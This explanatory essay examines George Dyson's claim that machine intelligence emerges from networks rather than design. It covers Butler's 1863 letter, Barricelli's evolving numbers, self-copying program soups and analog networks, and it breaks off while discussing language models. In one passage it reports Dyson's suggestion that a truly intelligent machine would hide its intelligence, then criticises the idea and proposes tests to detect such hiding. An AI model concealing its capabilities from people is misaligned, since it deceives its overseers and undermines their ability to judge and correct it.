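# George Dyson's argument that machine intelligence emerges from networks rather than design

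## What does George Dyson claim, and where does the idea come from?

George Dyson (born 1953) is an American historian of technology. Since 1997 he has argued that machine intelligence will arise from interactions among many programs, machines and people, without anyone designing it. The more familiar picture is of engineers deliberately building a thinking machine.

Dyson's parents were the physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. He grew up on the grounds of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the mathematician John von Neumann's group had built one of the first modern computers. He left at sixteen to live in a tree and work on boats, according to *Darwin among the Machines*, a review in *IEEE Micro* (Mateosian, 1997). In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), he told a gathering of researchers, "I'm not a scientist. I've never done science."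 In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Dyson, 2000), he told an audience at Wake Forest University that his method is to look for people who "predicted the present", since they may also have seen a little beyond it. His case therefore rests mostly on old books, half-forgotten experiments and the analogies between them.

His main works on the subject are:

- *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which makes the argument by way of a history of computing.
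- *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), a history of von Neumann's computer at Princeton.
- A 2015 essay for Edge, the literary agent John Brockman's online salon, in which Dyson turns from digital code to analog computing.
- Essays of 2019, for Edge and for Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, on the same theme.
- *Analogia* (2020), which gives that theme a book-length history.

### Samuel Butler's letter of 1863

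Dyson took the title of his 1997 book, *Darwin Among the Machines*, and much of its outlook from a letter printed in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. The letter was signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of Samuel Butler. Butler was then a sheep farmer in his twenties who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, and he later became a well-known novelist.

Butler applies Darwin's theory to tools. He writes that machines form a new kingdom after the mineral, vegetable and animal ones. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler says will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicts that machines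 will therefore become superior to people and keep them roughly as people keep horses and dogs. He expects machines to treat people well because they need human help to breed, feed and repair themselves. Butler ends by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, they are already slaves.

It is hard to tell how much of Butler's letter is a joke. Dyson calls Butler "a satirist by trade" in a passage in Goodreads' *Darwin Among the Machines Quotes*, but at Wake Forest he described the letter as a spoof by a man who was "actually quite serious". Dyson kept the letter's idea that machines evolve with people as their breeders and that each side comes to depend on the other, but he did not keep its call to arms.

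Dyson also drew on Butler's later quarrel with Darwin. Butler came to think that Darwin had left too much to chance, and that evolution has a cunning of its own, "inhering democratically within" living things. Dyson agrees, and told the Wake Forest audience that evolution is an intelligent process. The biologist Lynn Margulis reviewed Dyson's book in *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998) and sided with him and Butler on this point, though that put all three in a minority among students of evolution.

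A second New Zealand letter, signed "Lunaticus", describes a future in which the telegraph will let anyone learn, instantly and cheaply, whatever they want to know about anywhere else. Dyson attributes the letter to Butler because of its style. He reads it as a forecast of the World Wide Web, which he places "somewhere between mechanism and organism".

Neither letter describes a group mind, though. In the 1863 letter, watches and steam engines are separate creatures, and each kind improves separately. Dyson took the idea that many small things can add up to one larger intelligence from other sources, the earliest of which is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

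### The argument of 1997

Dyson's argument depends on two terms. *Collective intelligence* is problem-solving by a group of simpler units, such as neurons, people or programs, that none of them could do alone. *Emergence* occurs when a whole system has abilities that none of its parts has. In *Emergent Properties*, a self-confessed reductionist points out that emergence in a weak sense is ordinary. No single gas molecule has a pressure, for example, yet physicists can work out the pressure from the molecules. In a stronger sense, emergence also means that nobody could have predicted the new property from knowledge of the parts. Dyson means something like the stronger sense, since he writes in the book that emergent behaviour is whatever remains when all the explaining is done.

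Dyson never numbers the steps of his argument, and he spreads them over the closing pages of many chapters. Put in order, they run roughly as follows:

1. All intelligence is collective. A brain's intelligence comes from cells that have none, and it comes without a master plan: small mistakes gradually add up to what Dyson calls "random bits of wisdom", in a passage that Sasaki (2009), in *Review Darwin Among the Machines*, quotes.
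2. Brains are one case among many. Others are many-celled organisms, evolving species, markets and Hobbes's commonwealth.
3. Computer networks are now joining people and machines in the same way. "We are forming a complex collective organism composed of individual intelligences," Dyson writes, in a line that appears in Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, a review from 1997.
4. Therefore a larger intelligence can form out of people and machines together, and nobody need have designed it.

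Dyson's first premise is easier to accept because he defines intelligence broadly. He bases it on "the ability to be selective", which includes telling signal from noise and choosing a strategy that works, and elsewhere he treats it as efficient search. By that standard, a species that evolves a better wing through trial and error is intelligent. But the broad definition also limits his conclusion, because a network could search very well without understanding, wanting or being aware of anything.

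The examples in the second premise vary in strength. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes describes the state as an artificial man and asks why engines that move by springs and wheels should not have "an artificiall life". In Make's *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (2009), Dyson takes Hobbes to mean that people, their institutions and their machines would coalesce into a single being. This is an early statement of the collective idea, but a poor example of intelligence without design, because people create Hobbes's commonwealth by agreement and a sovereign directs it. The teams of human calculators that Suber lists among Dyson's examples in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* have a similar weakness. Each clerk does simple sums and the team solves a problem that none of them could solve alone, but somebody divided up the work.

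Markets fit better, because buyers and sellers each know a little, prices pass on what they know, and goods end up in places that no planner chose. Dyson regards economic principles as the only known way to get intelligent systems out of unintelligent parts. But traders are themselves intelligent, so the claim that intelligence can come from unintelligent parts has to rest on the biological cases, above all brains.

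Dyson has also praised a fable by the computer designer Danny Hillis, which Sasaki reprints, about how the human mind might be a partnership between apes and songs. In the fable, some apes like to imitate sounds. They repeat the catchier sequences, or songs, so these spread. Certain songs become associated with certain moods and occasions, so an ape who listens can learn that another has found food. Apes with a better memory for songs then do better than the rest, which gives the songs better hosts, and the apes and songs together eventually become humanity. The fable makes it easy to imagine a joint intelligence forming without a plan, but it is not evidence that one did.

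Suber noticed that Dyson ignores the stand-alone thinking machine of science fiction and most philosophy, the kind that passes a test of conversation and moves into a robot body. Dyson thinks that even Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed that test, never expected a single, explicitly programmed process to capture human intelligence. Cohen (1998) quotes the passage in *Darwin Among the Machines*. At Wake Forest, Dyson said he had "grave doubts" that he would live to see a machine that sits on a desk and understands jokes. That doubt now looks wrong, because chatbots explain jokes on request. His related claim that no engineer would program the whole thing looks more accurate, since these systems get their abilities largely from training data.

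### Did Dyson call the Internet sentient?

Reference works often credit Dyson with the view that the Internet is a living, sentient being. In July 1997, Brockman introduced an extract from Dyson's *Darwin among the machines* on Edge by writing that Dyson "views the World Wide Web as a globally networked, electronic, sentient being". Brockman's paragraph shares whole phrases with the publisher's description of the book, so the line may well be jacket copy. A review on the bookseller Fishpond's website puts part of the line in quotation marks, as if Dyson had written it.

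The extract, Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, does not contain the word "sentient". Dyson is cautious about whether the network will have a mind. He asks "what mind, if any" will grasp the ideas now coming together, and thinks it "too early in the game to expect an answer". He writes that digital computers are still "below the foundations of mind". Cohen quoted the sentence containing "if any", but still summarized the book's main claim as the inevitable evolution of a conscious mind. Mateosian, who read the book a year earlier, concluded that Dyson makes no predictions.

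Dyson is bolder about intelligence than about feeling. In the 1997 extract, he warns that people may be making a spectacular mistake when they judge machines unintelligent because each machine alone is unintelligent. In 2019 he told the Edge gathering that he had faith in AI: "I believe it exists, but we don't want proof." He added that the real test of an intelligent machine is whether it is clever enough to hide its intelligence. No observation could count against this later claim, since a network with no intelligence to hide would look exactly the same, so the more cautious 1997 version is the one worth debating.

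### How would a network come to think?

Suber, a philosopher, admired the book and found its history rich, but was frustrated by a thesis "lacking the detail which would make it more than merely suggestive". He thought the reflections that close each chapter were brief, sometimes oracular, and only loosely tied to the evidence before them. He allowed that the thesis might not yet be possible to state more exactly. Salon's reviewer complained that, however persuasive Dyson is, he never makes clear how routers, fast lines and huge amounts of data add up to a new intelligent species.

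Part of Dyson's answer is that the network includes people as well as routers. In an interview for the same review, he said that the Net would not run for a minute without the people at their desks. This makes his claim more believable but less surprising. People with computers can solve problems together that none of them could solve alone, but so could the staff of a shipping company in 1900. If most of the network's intelligence belongs to the people in it, then the network is a faster kind of institution, and not obviously a new kind of thing.

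In the extract, Dyson also raises the objection that software can't evolve as living things do because engineers write it on purpose. He replies that a program should be compared to a molecule of DNA, not to an organism. DNA depends on a cell to copy it, much as code depends on computers and their owners. This is a fair reply about copying, but it doesn't answer Salon's question, because something can be very good at getting itself copied without ever thinking, as cold viruses are.

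Dyson thinks nobody should expect a full explanation of how intelligence emerges from networks. He holds that the only true description of a complex system is the system itself, and he told Salon that one can "only sort of hint at things" and must rely on analogies. This fits his definition of emergence as whatever remains unexplained, but it leaves him unable to predict which networks will become intelligent and which will only get busier. Hillis, who described his own perspective in Edge's *Emergences* as closest to Dyson's, admitted to having "no answers" about how interactions among many simple things produce something more complicated.

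So Dyson's argument depends heavily on the brain. Here he borrows from Nils Barricelli, a mathematician who bred self-reproducing numbers in von Neumann's computer in the 1950s. Barricelli wrote that it would be odd to call a person unintelligent because no single neuron needs intelligence to do its job. He was right, and this answers the objection that a whole made of unintelligent parts must be unintelligent. But it shows only that some networks of unthinking parts can think, not that any network will once it has enough connections. A brain stops thinking during a generalised seizure, even though it has the same neurons and wiring as it had a minute earlier.

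Dyson half concedes this when he describes how nature grows far too many neurons and then prunes them to leave a network that, "if all goes well, becomes a mind". Pruning requires some way to tell good connections from bad ones. In an animal, experience does this over a lifetime, and natural selection did it over millions of years, because animals with worse brains left fewer young. Dyson suggests that money does it for the network. He said at Wake Forest that useful code attracts funds, which pay for more of it. This selective pressure is real and probably explains a good deal of why software improves. But it rewards each program for what its own users will pay for, and there is only one Internet, so selection cannot choose among rival Internets. It is far from clear that pressure on the separate parts would ever produce a whole that thinks. Barricelli had at least tried to find out how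 far such a process could go, on a machine with five kilobytes of memory.

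## Can intelligence arise among programs that nobody designed to think?

Barricelli (1912–1993) came to Princeton in the spring of 1953 to test a theory called *symbiogenesis*, which holds that complex organisms arise when simpler ones unite permanently. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named the theory in 1909. Dyson recounts in his 1997 extract that few biologists outside Russia took it seriously until Lynn Margulis made it respectable again.

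Barricelli thought Darwin's theory was incomplete without symbiogenesis, the joining of simple organisms into more complex ones. A gene that can take only two forms cannot evolve far, because once the better form is selected, there is no variation left to select from. But if twenty such genes join together, the resulting organism has 2²⁰ possible varieties, or about a million. Barricelli wanted to know whether things that reproduce, mutate and depend on one another would start to evolve. He chose numbers over bacteria because he could be sure that numbers had no hidden abilities.

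Barricelli described the first experiments in an Italian journal in 1954, and the paper appeared in English only in 2026, as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*. Taylor and Bianchi (2026) call the 1954 paper the earliest publication they know of on computational evolution and artificial life in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*.

### How the numbers reproduced

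Barricelli's universe was a ring of 512 squares in the computer's memory. Each square was empty or held an eight-bit number. He drew the starting numbers from a shuffled deck of playing cards, and the computer then worked out one generation after another. Barricelli's *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, published in 1962, gives the basic rules:

1. A positive number *n* moves *n* squares to the right in the next generation. A negative number moves to the left in the same way.
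2. If a different number, *m*, occupied the landing square in the old generation, a second copy of *n* appears *m* squares from where *n* started (to the left if *m* is negative). If that square was also occupied, the step repeats.
3. If two different numbers land on the same square, the square stays empty or, in some versions, receives a new number. This is a mutation.

A number on its own can therefore move but never multiply. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, who rebuilt the system on modern computers, illustrate the rule with a 4 and a −3. Suppose the 4 starts in square 10 and the −3 in square 14:

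| Generation | Where the 4s are | Where the −3 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 7, 14 | 11 |
| 2 | 4, 11, 18 | 8 |

The 4 moves four squares right, to square 14. The −3 was in that square, so a second 4 appears in square 7, three squares to the left of where the first one started. The −3 moves left to square 11, which was empty, so it makes no extra copy. In the next generation, the 4 in square 7 lands where the −3 was and is copied again, while the 4 in square 14 lands on an empty square and only moves. Each generation adds one 4, and there is still only one −3.

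Some combinations do better than this because every number in them helps keep the pattern going. Barricelli's first example is (5, −3, 1, −3, 0, −3, 1, 0), where 0 marks an empty square. If copies of this pattern fill the universe, the rules reproduce it in every generation, five squares further to the right. Barricelli called such a pattern a symbioorganism, though "numerical organism" is a plainer name.

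### What evolved, and what did not

Barricelli ran experiments in 1953, 1954 and 1956, some for more than 5,000 generations, and saw behaviour that biologists would recognise. Some organisms were parasites. One lost its numbers one by one when alone, but next to the simple organism (1, −1) it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed its host. Organisms could also repair damage together, a small but real case of emergence. When Barricelli deleted many of the numbers from a row of neighbouring copies, the row rebuilt the original pattern within a few generations, though none of the damaged copies could have done so alone.

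Organisms could also cross. When Barricelli placed (9, −11, 1, −7) to the left of (5, −11, 1, −3), they produced (5, −11, 1, −7), which has the 5 from the right parent, the −7 from the left, and the two numbers they share. In a 1957 paper that Dyson quotes, Barricelli reported that most of the new varieties able to spread came from crossing, even though mutations were much more frequent. His 1962 summary makes a weaker claim, that crossing and mutation both played a central part.

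The clearest evidence of adaptation comes from contests Barricelli staged between organisms from different stages of one experiment. When he put an organism from generation 5,000 beside a related one from generation 1,800, the earlier type vanished within about 25 generations. So the later organism was better at surviving in that universe.

Left alone, though, evolution tended to stop within a few hundred generations, when one simple organism filled the whole universe. In other runs a parasite killed its hosts and then starved. Barricelli kept evolution going by using different mutation rules in different regions and by swapping stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between universes every 200 or 500 generations. He admitted that he did not fully understand why this worked, and that it would probably fail with other combinations of rules. Although nobody designed the winning organisms, Barricelli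 worked hard on the conditions that let them keep evolving.

Barricelli also wanted to see whether numerical organisms could learn to do something other than survive. In 1959 and 1960 he used an IBM 704 computer to evolve organisms that played Tac-Tix, a simple board game on a six-by-six grid. A separate program read each organism's numbers as instructions for choosing moves. When two organisms tried to reproduce into the same space, they played a game and the winner reproduced.

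The organisms improved slowly. Barricelli estimated that they might need 10,000 generations, or about 80 hours of machine time, to play better than a human beginner does in the first few games. They reached that level briefly in 1963, on the more powerful Atlas computer at Manchester, and then got no better. Barricelli blamed the limits on machine time and on the number of instructions each organism could use, which may be right, but he had no results from a longer run to support it.

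Tac-Tix shows that selection can find a strategy that nobody wrote. But Barricelli had picked the game, built the system that turned numbers into moves, and made winning the condition for reproducing. We can't tell from this whether skill at games, or at anything else, would appear in a universe where nobody rewarded it.

### From numerical organisms to the software industry

In his 1997 extract, Dyson treats ordinary software as the next stage of Barricelli's experiment. The simplest units were order codes, the basic instructions of early computers. Programmers combined working sequences of these codes into subroutines, then organised subroutines into languages. By the 1960s there were operating systems, which Dyson calls "complex numerical symbioorganisms", and other programs lived on them as partners or parasites. Machines that could run the popular languages did well, as did languages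 that many machines could run.

Dyson supports his argument with figures for the growth of software. IBM's model 650 came with 6,000 lines of code in 1954, while the first release of IBM's OS/360 operating system in 1966 had almost 400,000 instructions. In the 1970s cheap microprocessors multiplied the number of computers that could run programs, and people copied, borrowed and stole code on floppy disks. Networks then let one successful program run in millions of places at once. Dyson expected languages such as Java to let pieces of code on different machines combine into larger structures across the Internet.

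Dyson borrows the logic from symbiogenesis. It is easier to make a sentence by combining words than letters, and a book by combining chapters than words. Each level of working parts makes the next level more likely. This describes programming quite well, since programmers build new software largely out of old software.

Barricelli himself was more careful. He warned readers not to credit his organisms with too many of the properties of living things, and took no responsibility for conclusions that did not strictly follow from his facts. Dyson also cites an awkward figure. OS/360 took 5,000 programmer-years to write and debug, whereas Barricelli's organisms formed in seconds without a programmer.

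### Is software like DNA?

Dyson answers this objection by comparing a program to a molecule of DNA rather than to a whole organism. He relies on his father Freeman Dyson's distinction between *replication*, which makes an exact copy, and *reproduction*, which makes a similar one. DNA replicates, while cells and animals only reproduce, with their DNA replicating in the process.

Freeman Dyson suggested that life may have begun twice, once as primitive cells that could feed and reproduce imprecisely without genes, and once as molecules that could replicate but had no metabolism of their own. These molecules may first have infected the cells as parasites and later become their genes. George Dyson sees the same division in computing, where hardware provides the metabolism and code replicates. On this view, needing a host makes software more like early life.

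The analogy does not explain where new versions come from. Mutations in DNA happen whether or not they would be useful, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug knows what the fix is for. Much of the improvement in software therefore comes from programmers' foresight, and selection mainly determines which of their programs last.

Crops evolve even though plant breeders have purposes, and Dyson could say the same of software, since nobody planned the software industry as a whole. But in 2019 he said that he was interested in "AI that evolves in the wild", not the domesticated kind that people try to sell. By that standard, most of the software in his 1997 story is domesticated, as crops are. Programs that appear and spread without a programmer would be better evidence for his view.

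### Self-copying programs from random code

For decades, most experiments on evolving software began with a program that somebody had written. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the best-known case, Tierra, in which Thomas Ray wrote a self-copying program by hand and let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites and partners evolved among the descendants.

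The main experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with no self-replicating program and no reward for copying. It used a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each of which began as 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result, and split it in two again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran.

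Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To rule out luck in the starting soup, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran another 1,000 soups for only 128 epochs, and just three showed a takeover. When they switched off random mutation, takeovers happened about as often as before or slightly more often. They concluded that the copiers came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

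A follow-up from Google, with two of the same authors, changes that conclusion. The 2024 team could detect a self-copying program only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds the first one directly, by checking whether a program still works and still matches its original after several rounds of copying. They then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

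| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Interaction beat plain random guessing by a factor of about six, but random guessing with a better mix of ingredients did much better than interaction. The value 64 helps because it is the distance between the starts of a program and its partner. Interaction was still necessary for a self-copier to spread, because a program that never interacts with another has nothing to copy itself onto.

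Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-copiers had to form by combining smaller copied pieces, as symbiogenesis would suggest. When they kept such combinations from building up beyond a low limit, self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly, but no longer took over the soup.

By contrast, *Symbiogenesis*, a 2026 paper on the modern reconstruction of Barricelli's system, reports that symbiotic interaction starts self-replication there. But under Barricelli's rules, a number can multiply only with the help of a different number, so symbiosis was bound to be necessary. The Google soup is a fairer test because a program in it can copy itself without another program's help, and the case for symbiogenesis looks weaker there.

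Self-copiers do not arise in every programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can in principle compute anything. Their handwritten self-copiers spread quickly through a SUBLEQ soup, but none arose unaided, even after billions of program runs. The team suspects that the length of the shortest possible copier matters. The shortest they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes, but even a variant with a 25-byte copier produced none.

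### How far is this from intelligence?

These experiments give good evidence for self-replication without a designer, and some evidence for adaptation. Barricelli's later organisms defeated earlier ones. In another of the 2024 experiments, which imitated a real processor, the Z80, early self-copiers gave way to more robust ones that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory.

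General intelligence goes much further, since it means solving many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. The closest these experiments came was beginner-level play at one board game, which required a selection rule written for the purpose. Biological evolution shows that self-copying molecules can eventually give rise to human brains, but the soups don't show how long a similar process would take in a computer or what conditions it would need. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity can arise in this way.

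An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions in software, often over many steps. Groups of agents raise a different question, because engineers build and train the models before people connect them and give them jobs. A team that outperformed each of its members would have collective intelligence, but the members would already be intelligent, like the traders in Dyson's markets. An engineer might also have divided up the work, as somebody did for Dyson's human calculators.

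A fair comparison should also give the single agent as much computing as the whole team, because ten agents use roughly ten times as much as one. The most relevant case for Dyson would be agents with different owners that meet online and come to divide up work that nobody assigned to the group. Ashford and colleagues argue that symbiosis and collective intelligence have much in common, and cite game-theoretic work in which agents that merge become better at solving problems. But their own experiments use number patterns and simulated DNA, so they leave the question about AI agents open.

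### Could anyone detect a hidden intelligence?

Barricelli thought people had already overlooked one form of intelligence, evolution. He argued that a species is organised to solve new problems quickly, and that intelligence tests mainly measure problem-solving. In 1963 he suggested that denying evolution's intelligence might be a spectacular example of the misunderstandings that can arise "before two alien forms of intelligence become aware of one another".

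Dyson made a similar-sounding but much stronger claim in 2019, when he said that a truly intelligent machine would hide its intelligence. He based it on a story about a meeting in honour of von Neumann, where a mathematician used game theory to argue that if there is a God, she does better by not revealing herself. Dyson thought AI was in the same position. When another speaker, Caroline Jones, asked whether he meant that people should trust AI to be benign, he said no, and added, "Lack of proof is not proof of lack of existence."

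That is logically correct, but a lack of evidence is still a reason for doubt when people have looked where evidence ought to be. Barricelli described an intelligence that people fail to recognise, and a better test could help them recognise it. Researchers could choose in advance a problem that no person or program on a network can solve alone, and see whether the network solves it without anyone organising the effort. They could then cut some of the connections and see whether the ability disappears.

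An intelligence that hides on purpose could defeat that test, but it would first have to know that people were watching, predict how they would react, and have some reason to care. If intelligence emerges gradually, as Dyson believes, there should be a long earlier stage in which a network is clever enough for people to notice but not yet able to hide. Barricelli's Tac-Tix players took thousands of generations to reach beginner level, and he could measure their skill throughout.

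## Why did Dyson turn to analog networks, and do today's models bear this out?

In 1997 Dyson expected machine intelligence to grow out of programs that copy themselves and combine, much as Barricelli's numbers did. By 2019 he was telling people to look for it in networks with no program. He changed his mind over about a decade, largely because of Google.

### From evolving code to connections

Google engineers invited Dyson to visit in October 2005, sixty years after von Neumann proposed his computer. In *Turing's Cathedral*, an essay for Edge, Dyson (2005) compared the company to a medieval cathedral under construction, where everyone carves a stone and "some invisible architect" gets the pieces to fit. However, real cathedrals had master masons, and Google had managers. One of his hosts told him that Google was scanning books "to be read by an AI."

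Dyson's essay already contains hints of the change. In an ordinary computer, each instruction refers to an exact place in memory, and one wrong bit can stop the whole program. In a living cell, a molecule acts on the next suitable molecule that comes along, wherever it is. Dyson thought search engines were bringing this looser method to computing, because they find things by content rather than by address. He also compared a search engine to a nervous system, since both depend on what connects to what, and how often. He was following von Neumann, who wrote late in life that the brain's messages are statistical, so the frequency of pulses matters more than the exact position of each one. But Dyson still expected the interesting developments to come from code. He wrote that self-directed codes would colonise the digital world once search engines had mapped it.

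In Dyson's short story *Engineers' Dreams* (2008), a retired engineer at Google studies the network's traffic on an old oscilloscope and wonders, "What if analog was not really over?" Dyson made the claim outright in Edge's *Analog Computing*, his answer to the salon's annual question for 2011, where he called search engines and social networks analog computers. He repeated it in *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), the book that shares its title with the essay. Yet in Kelly's *Q&A* (2012), an interview for *Wired*, he still drew on the older idea, describing "digital organisms" that replicate and evolve.

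By 2015, Dyson's main argument had come to center on analog networks. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) wrote that no single deterministic machine, one that always does the same thing from the same starting point, will ever think as people do. He argued that creative thinking needs machines that can make mistakes, abandon logic and learn. He made an exception for unpredictable networks of deterministic machines, and said that at least one such network has learned to think, presumably meaning the brain.

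Dyson also argued that digital code is better suited to inheritance than to real-time control. Nature uses DNA, a digital code, to pass instructions between generations, where it helps that a small edit can change the result. In a system that has to control a body from one millisecond to the next, the same sensitivity is "a crippling handicap", so animals rely on nervous systems.

*Analogia* (2020) turns this into a history with four epochs, which Dyson sets out in the opening chapter, Macmillan's *The Leibniz Archipelago*:

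1. Before industry, people had only what they could make by hand, and nature was in control.
2. In the industrial epoch, machines began to reproduce other machines, and nature began to fall under mechanical control.
3. In the digital epoch, codes began to copy themselves, as only living things had done before.
4. In the present epoch, networks of machines have come to work more like nature, and people are "still in the loop but no longer in control".

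The 1997 book belongs to the third epoch. Dyson kept its two main ideas, that intelligence comes from many parts and that nobody designs the whole, but he moved the intelligence from the code to the connections. This helps him answer the old objection that programmers write software on purpose. If the intelligence lies in the connections, programmers can write every line of code and the network may still do things that none of them designed.

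### What Dyson means by analog computing

Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, admits there is "no precise distinction" between digital and analog computing. Roughly, digital computing works on whole numbers and strings of bits in discrete steps, while analog computing works on smoothly varying quantities in continuous time.

His example is finding the middle of a road. The digital method is to measure the width with a tape marked in centimetres and divide by two. If the width is 743 centimetres, half is 371.5, which you have to round because the tape has no half centimetres. The analog method is to stretch a piece of string across the road and fold it in half. The string can be any length, so there is nothing to round, and folding it halves the length without any arithmetic.

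Engineers use the term "analog computer" more narrowly than Dyson does, mainly for a device that solves differential equations directly. Columbia University's *Back to analog computing* explains that such machines fell out of use in the 1970s because they were inaccurate and hard to program. Dyson also counts any system whose complexity lies in "network topology, not in code", meaning in how its parts are connected. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (2023) lists slime moulds, ant colonies and human decision-making networks among the systems that researchers have similarly treated as computers.

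### The map that changes the traffic

Dyson's best example of an analog network is a live traffic map. It works like this:

1. A company gives drivers a free map. In exchange, their phones report where they are and how fast they are moving.
2. The company's computers combine the reports to show how fast traffic is moving on each road.
3. Some drivers see that the main road is slow and take a side road.
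4. The main road speeds up and the side road slows down. The phones report the new speeds, the map changes, and the next drivers choose differently.

The map now helps cause the traffic it shows. Cars end up spread across the two roads in proportions that no driver or programmer chose, which is a modest case of emergence. Dyson overstates this when he calls the result "a fully decentralized control system", because the company's program still merges the reports and recommends routes.

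Dyson gives a similar account of search engines, which start by recording how things connect and which results people click on. In the 2012 book, he describes a search engine as a deterministic machine except at the points where people choose, and each choice then affects later results. He had already called people "statistically critical synapses" in this network in *The Gödel-to-Google Net*. He thinks people gradually come to take a thing's meaning from whatever the search engine connects it to.

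Dyson's third case is social networks. A small school could keep a list of who is friends with whom, but a list for 500 million people would always be out of date. The important difference is that a social network's members update the list themselves, and before long they conduct their friendships through it. Dyson contrasts this with a database, which is misleading, since Facebook does keep its users' friendships in databases.

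Dyson calls all of this analog, even though it runs on digital computers, because a whole can work differently from its parts. Electrons come in whole units, but a vacuum tube responds to the size of a current, which contains so many electrons that it rises and falls smoothly. Engineers once built digital computers from these analog devices by treating only certain levels as meaningful. Dyson thinks large networks now do the reverse, and writes that "bits are the new electrons." Each phone's report is a string of bits, but the average speed of thousands of cars changes almost smoothly, and losing one report makes hardly any difference.

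Dyson is right that a system can be digital at one level and close to continuous at another. But this doesn't let the network do anything a digital computer can't, because an ordinary program calculates the average. The arrangement isn't new, either. In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) grants that economies have long been networks of this kind, and that for most of history their information moved "at the speed of gold and silver".

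### The objections at the Edge meeting

Dyson put his case to a group of scientists and engineers in a discussion that Edge published in August 2019, and they criticized much of it. He had included an analogy from the mathematics of infinity, saying that even the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum, just as any piece of a line contains infinitely many points, like the whole line.

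When Hillis asked whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete, Dyson said, "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it."

Hillis saw the choice between analog and digital as a matter of engineering. Every real signal contains noise. Analog systems generally deal with it by filtering out some frequencies, and digital systems by ruling out in-between values. Either kind can be as precise as its builder needs. Hillis agreed that engineers had overused digital technology, which uses a lot of power, but he didn't accept that the two kinds of computation differ fundamentally. As for the line, he pointed out that half a signal has twice as much noise relative to its size.

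Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, put a price on precision. For a given system, he said, the size of the fluctuations multiplied by the power consumed is constant, so halving the fluctuations takes twice the power. Seth Lloyd, another MIT physicist, thought Claude Shannon had settled the whole question in the 1940s with his mathematical theory of communication. Shannon's best-known formula gives the greatest number of bits per second that a noisy channel can carry without error:

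*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. With a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. A continuous signal could take infinitely many values in theory, but noise makes most of them impossible to tell apart. The precision of Dyson's string is also limited, because the string stretches and the fold has some thickness, so a good enough tape measure will be just as precise.

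Tom Griffiths, who studies human cognition, added that noise can push people towards digital signals. In an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues, people tried to reproduce sounds made on a slide whistle. As the sounds passed from one person to the next, they quickly turned into separate, repeated elements, which suggests that digital coding can also emerge without a designer.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that organisation matters more than whether a machine is analog or digital, because organisation affects how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Hillis complained that people were using "analog" in two unrelated senses. It can mean continuous, or it can mean that a computer resembles the thing it computes about, as a map resembles the land. He said that whether the algorithm is stored separately or built into the structure was another issue.

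The string is persuasive because its length varies continuously and matches the width of the road, and because it needs no instructions for dividing by two. Only the last of these properties remains a serious difference between kinds of machine. Dyson himself moved towards this distinction during the discussion, when he said that nervous systems have no algorithm and that "we're so obsessed that there has to be an algorithm."

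Put that way, the disagreement is as old as AI. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, which gave the field its name. The proposal included the conjecture that any feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", but also plans to study neural networks. *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind* reprints a 1983 passage in which Allen Newell, one of AI's founders, describes an early split between researchers who used programs and researchers who used networks of continuous variables, the side Dyson takes.

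### Do large language models fit?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It turns a passage into numbers, combines them with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a computer compares each prediction with the actual next word, works out how a small change in each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Companies then train the model further, for example to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers.

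Nobody writes the rules of grammar into a language model, so it has to learn them. The political scientist Yascha Mounk gives the example that English speakers say "the little warm red house" and not "the warm little red house", though few could explain why. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Mounk that he doesn't believe in a universal grammar and that language models don't support the idea either.

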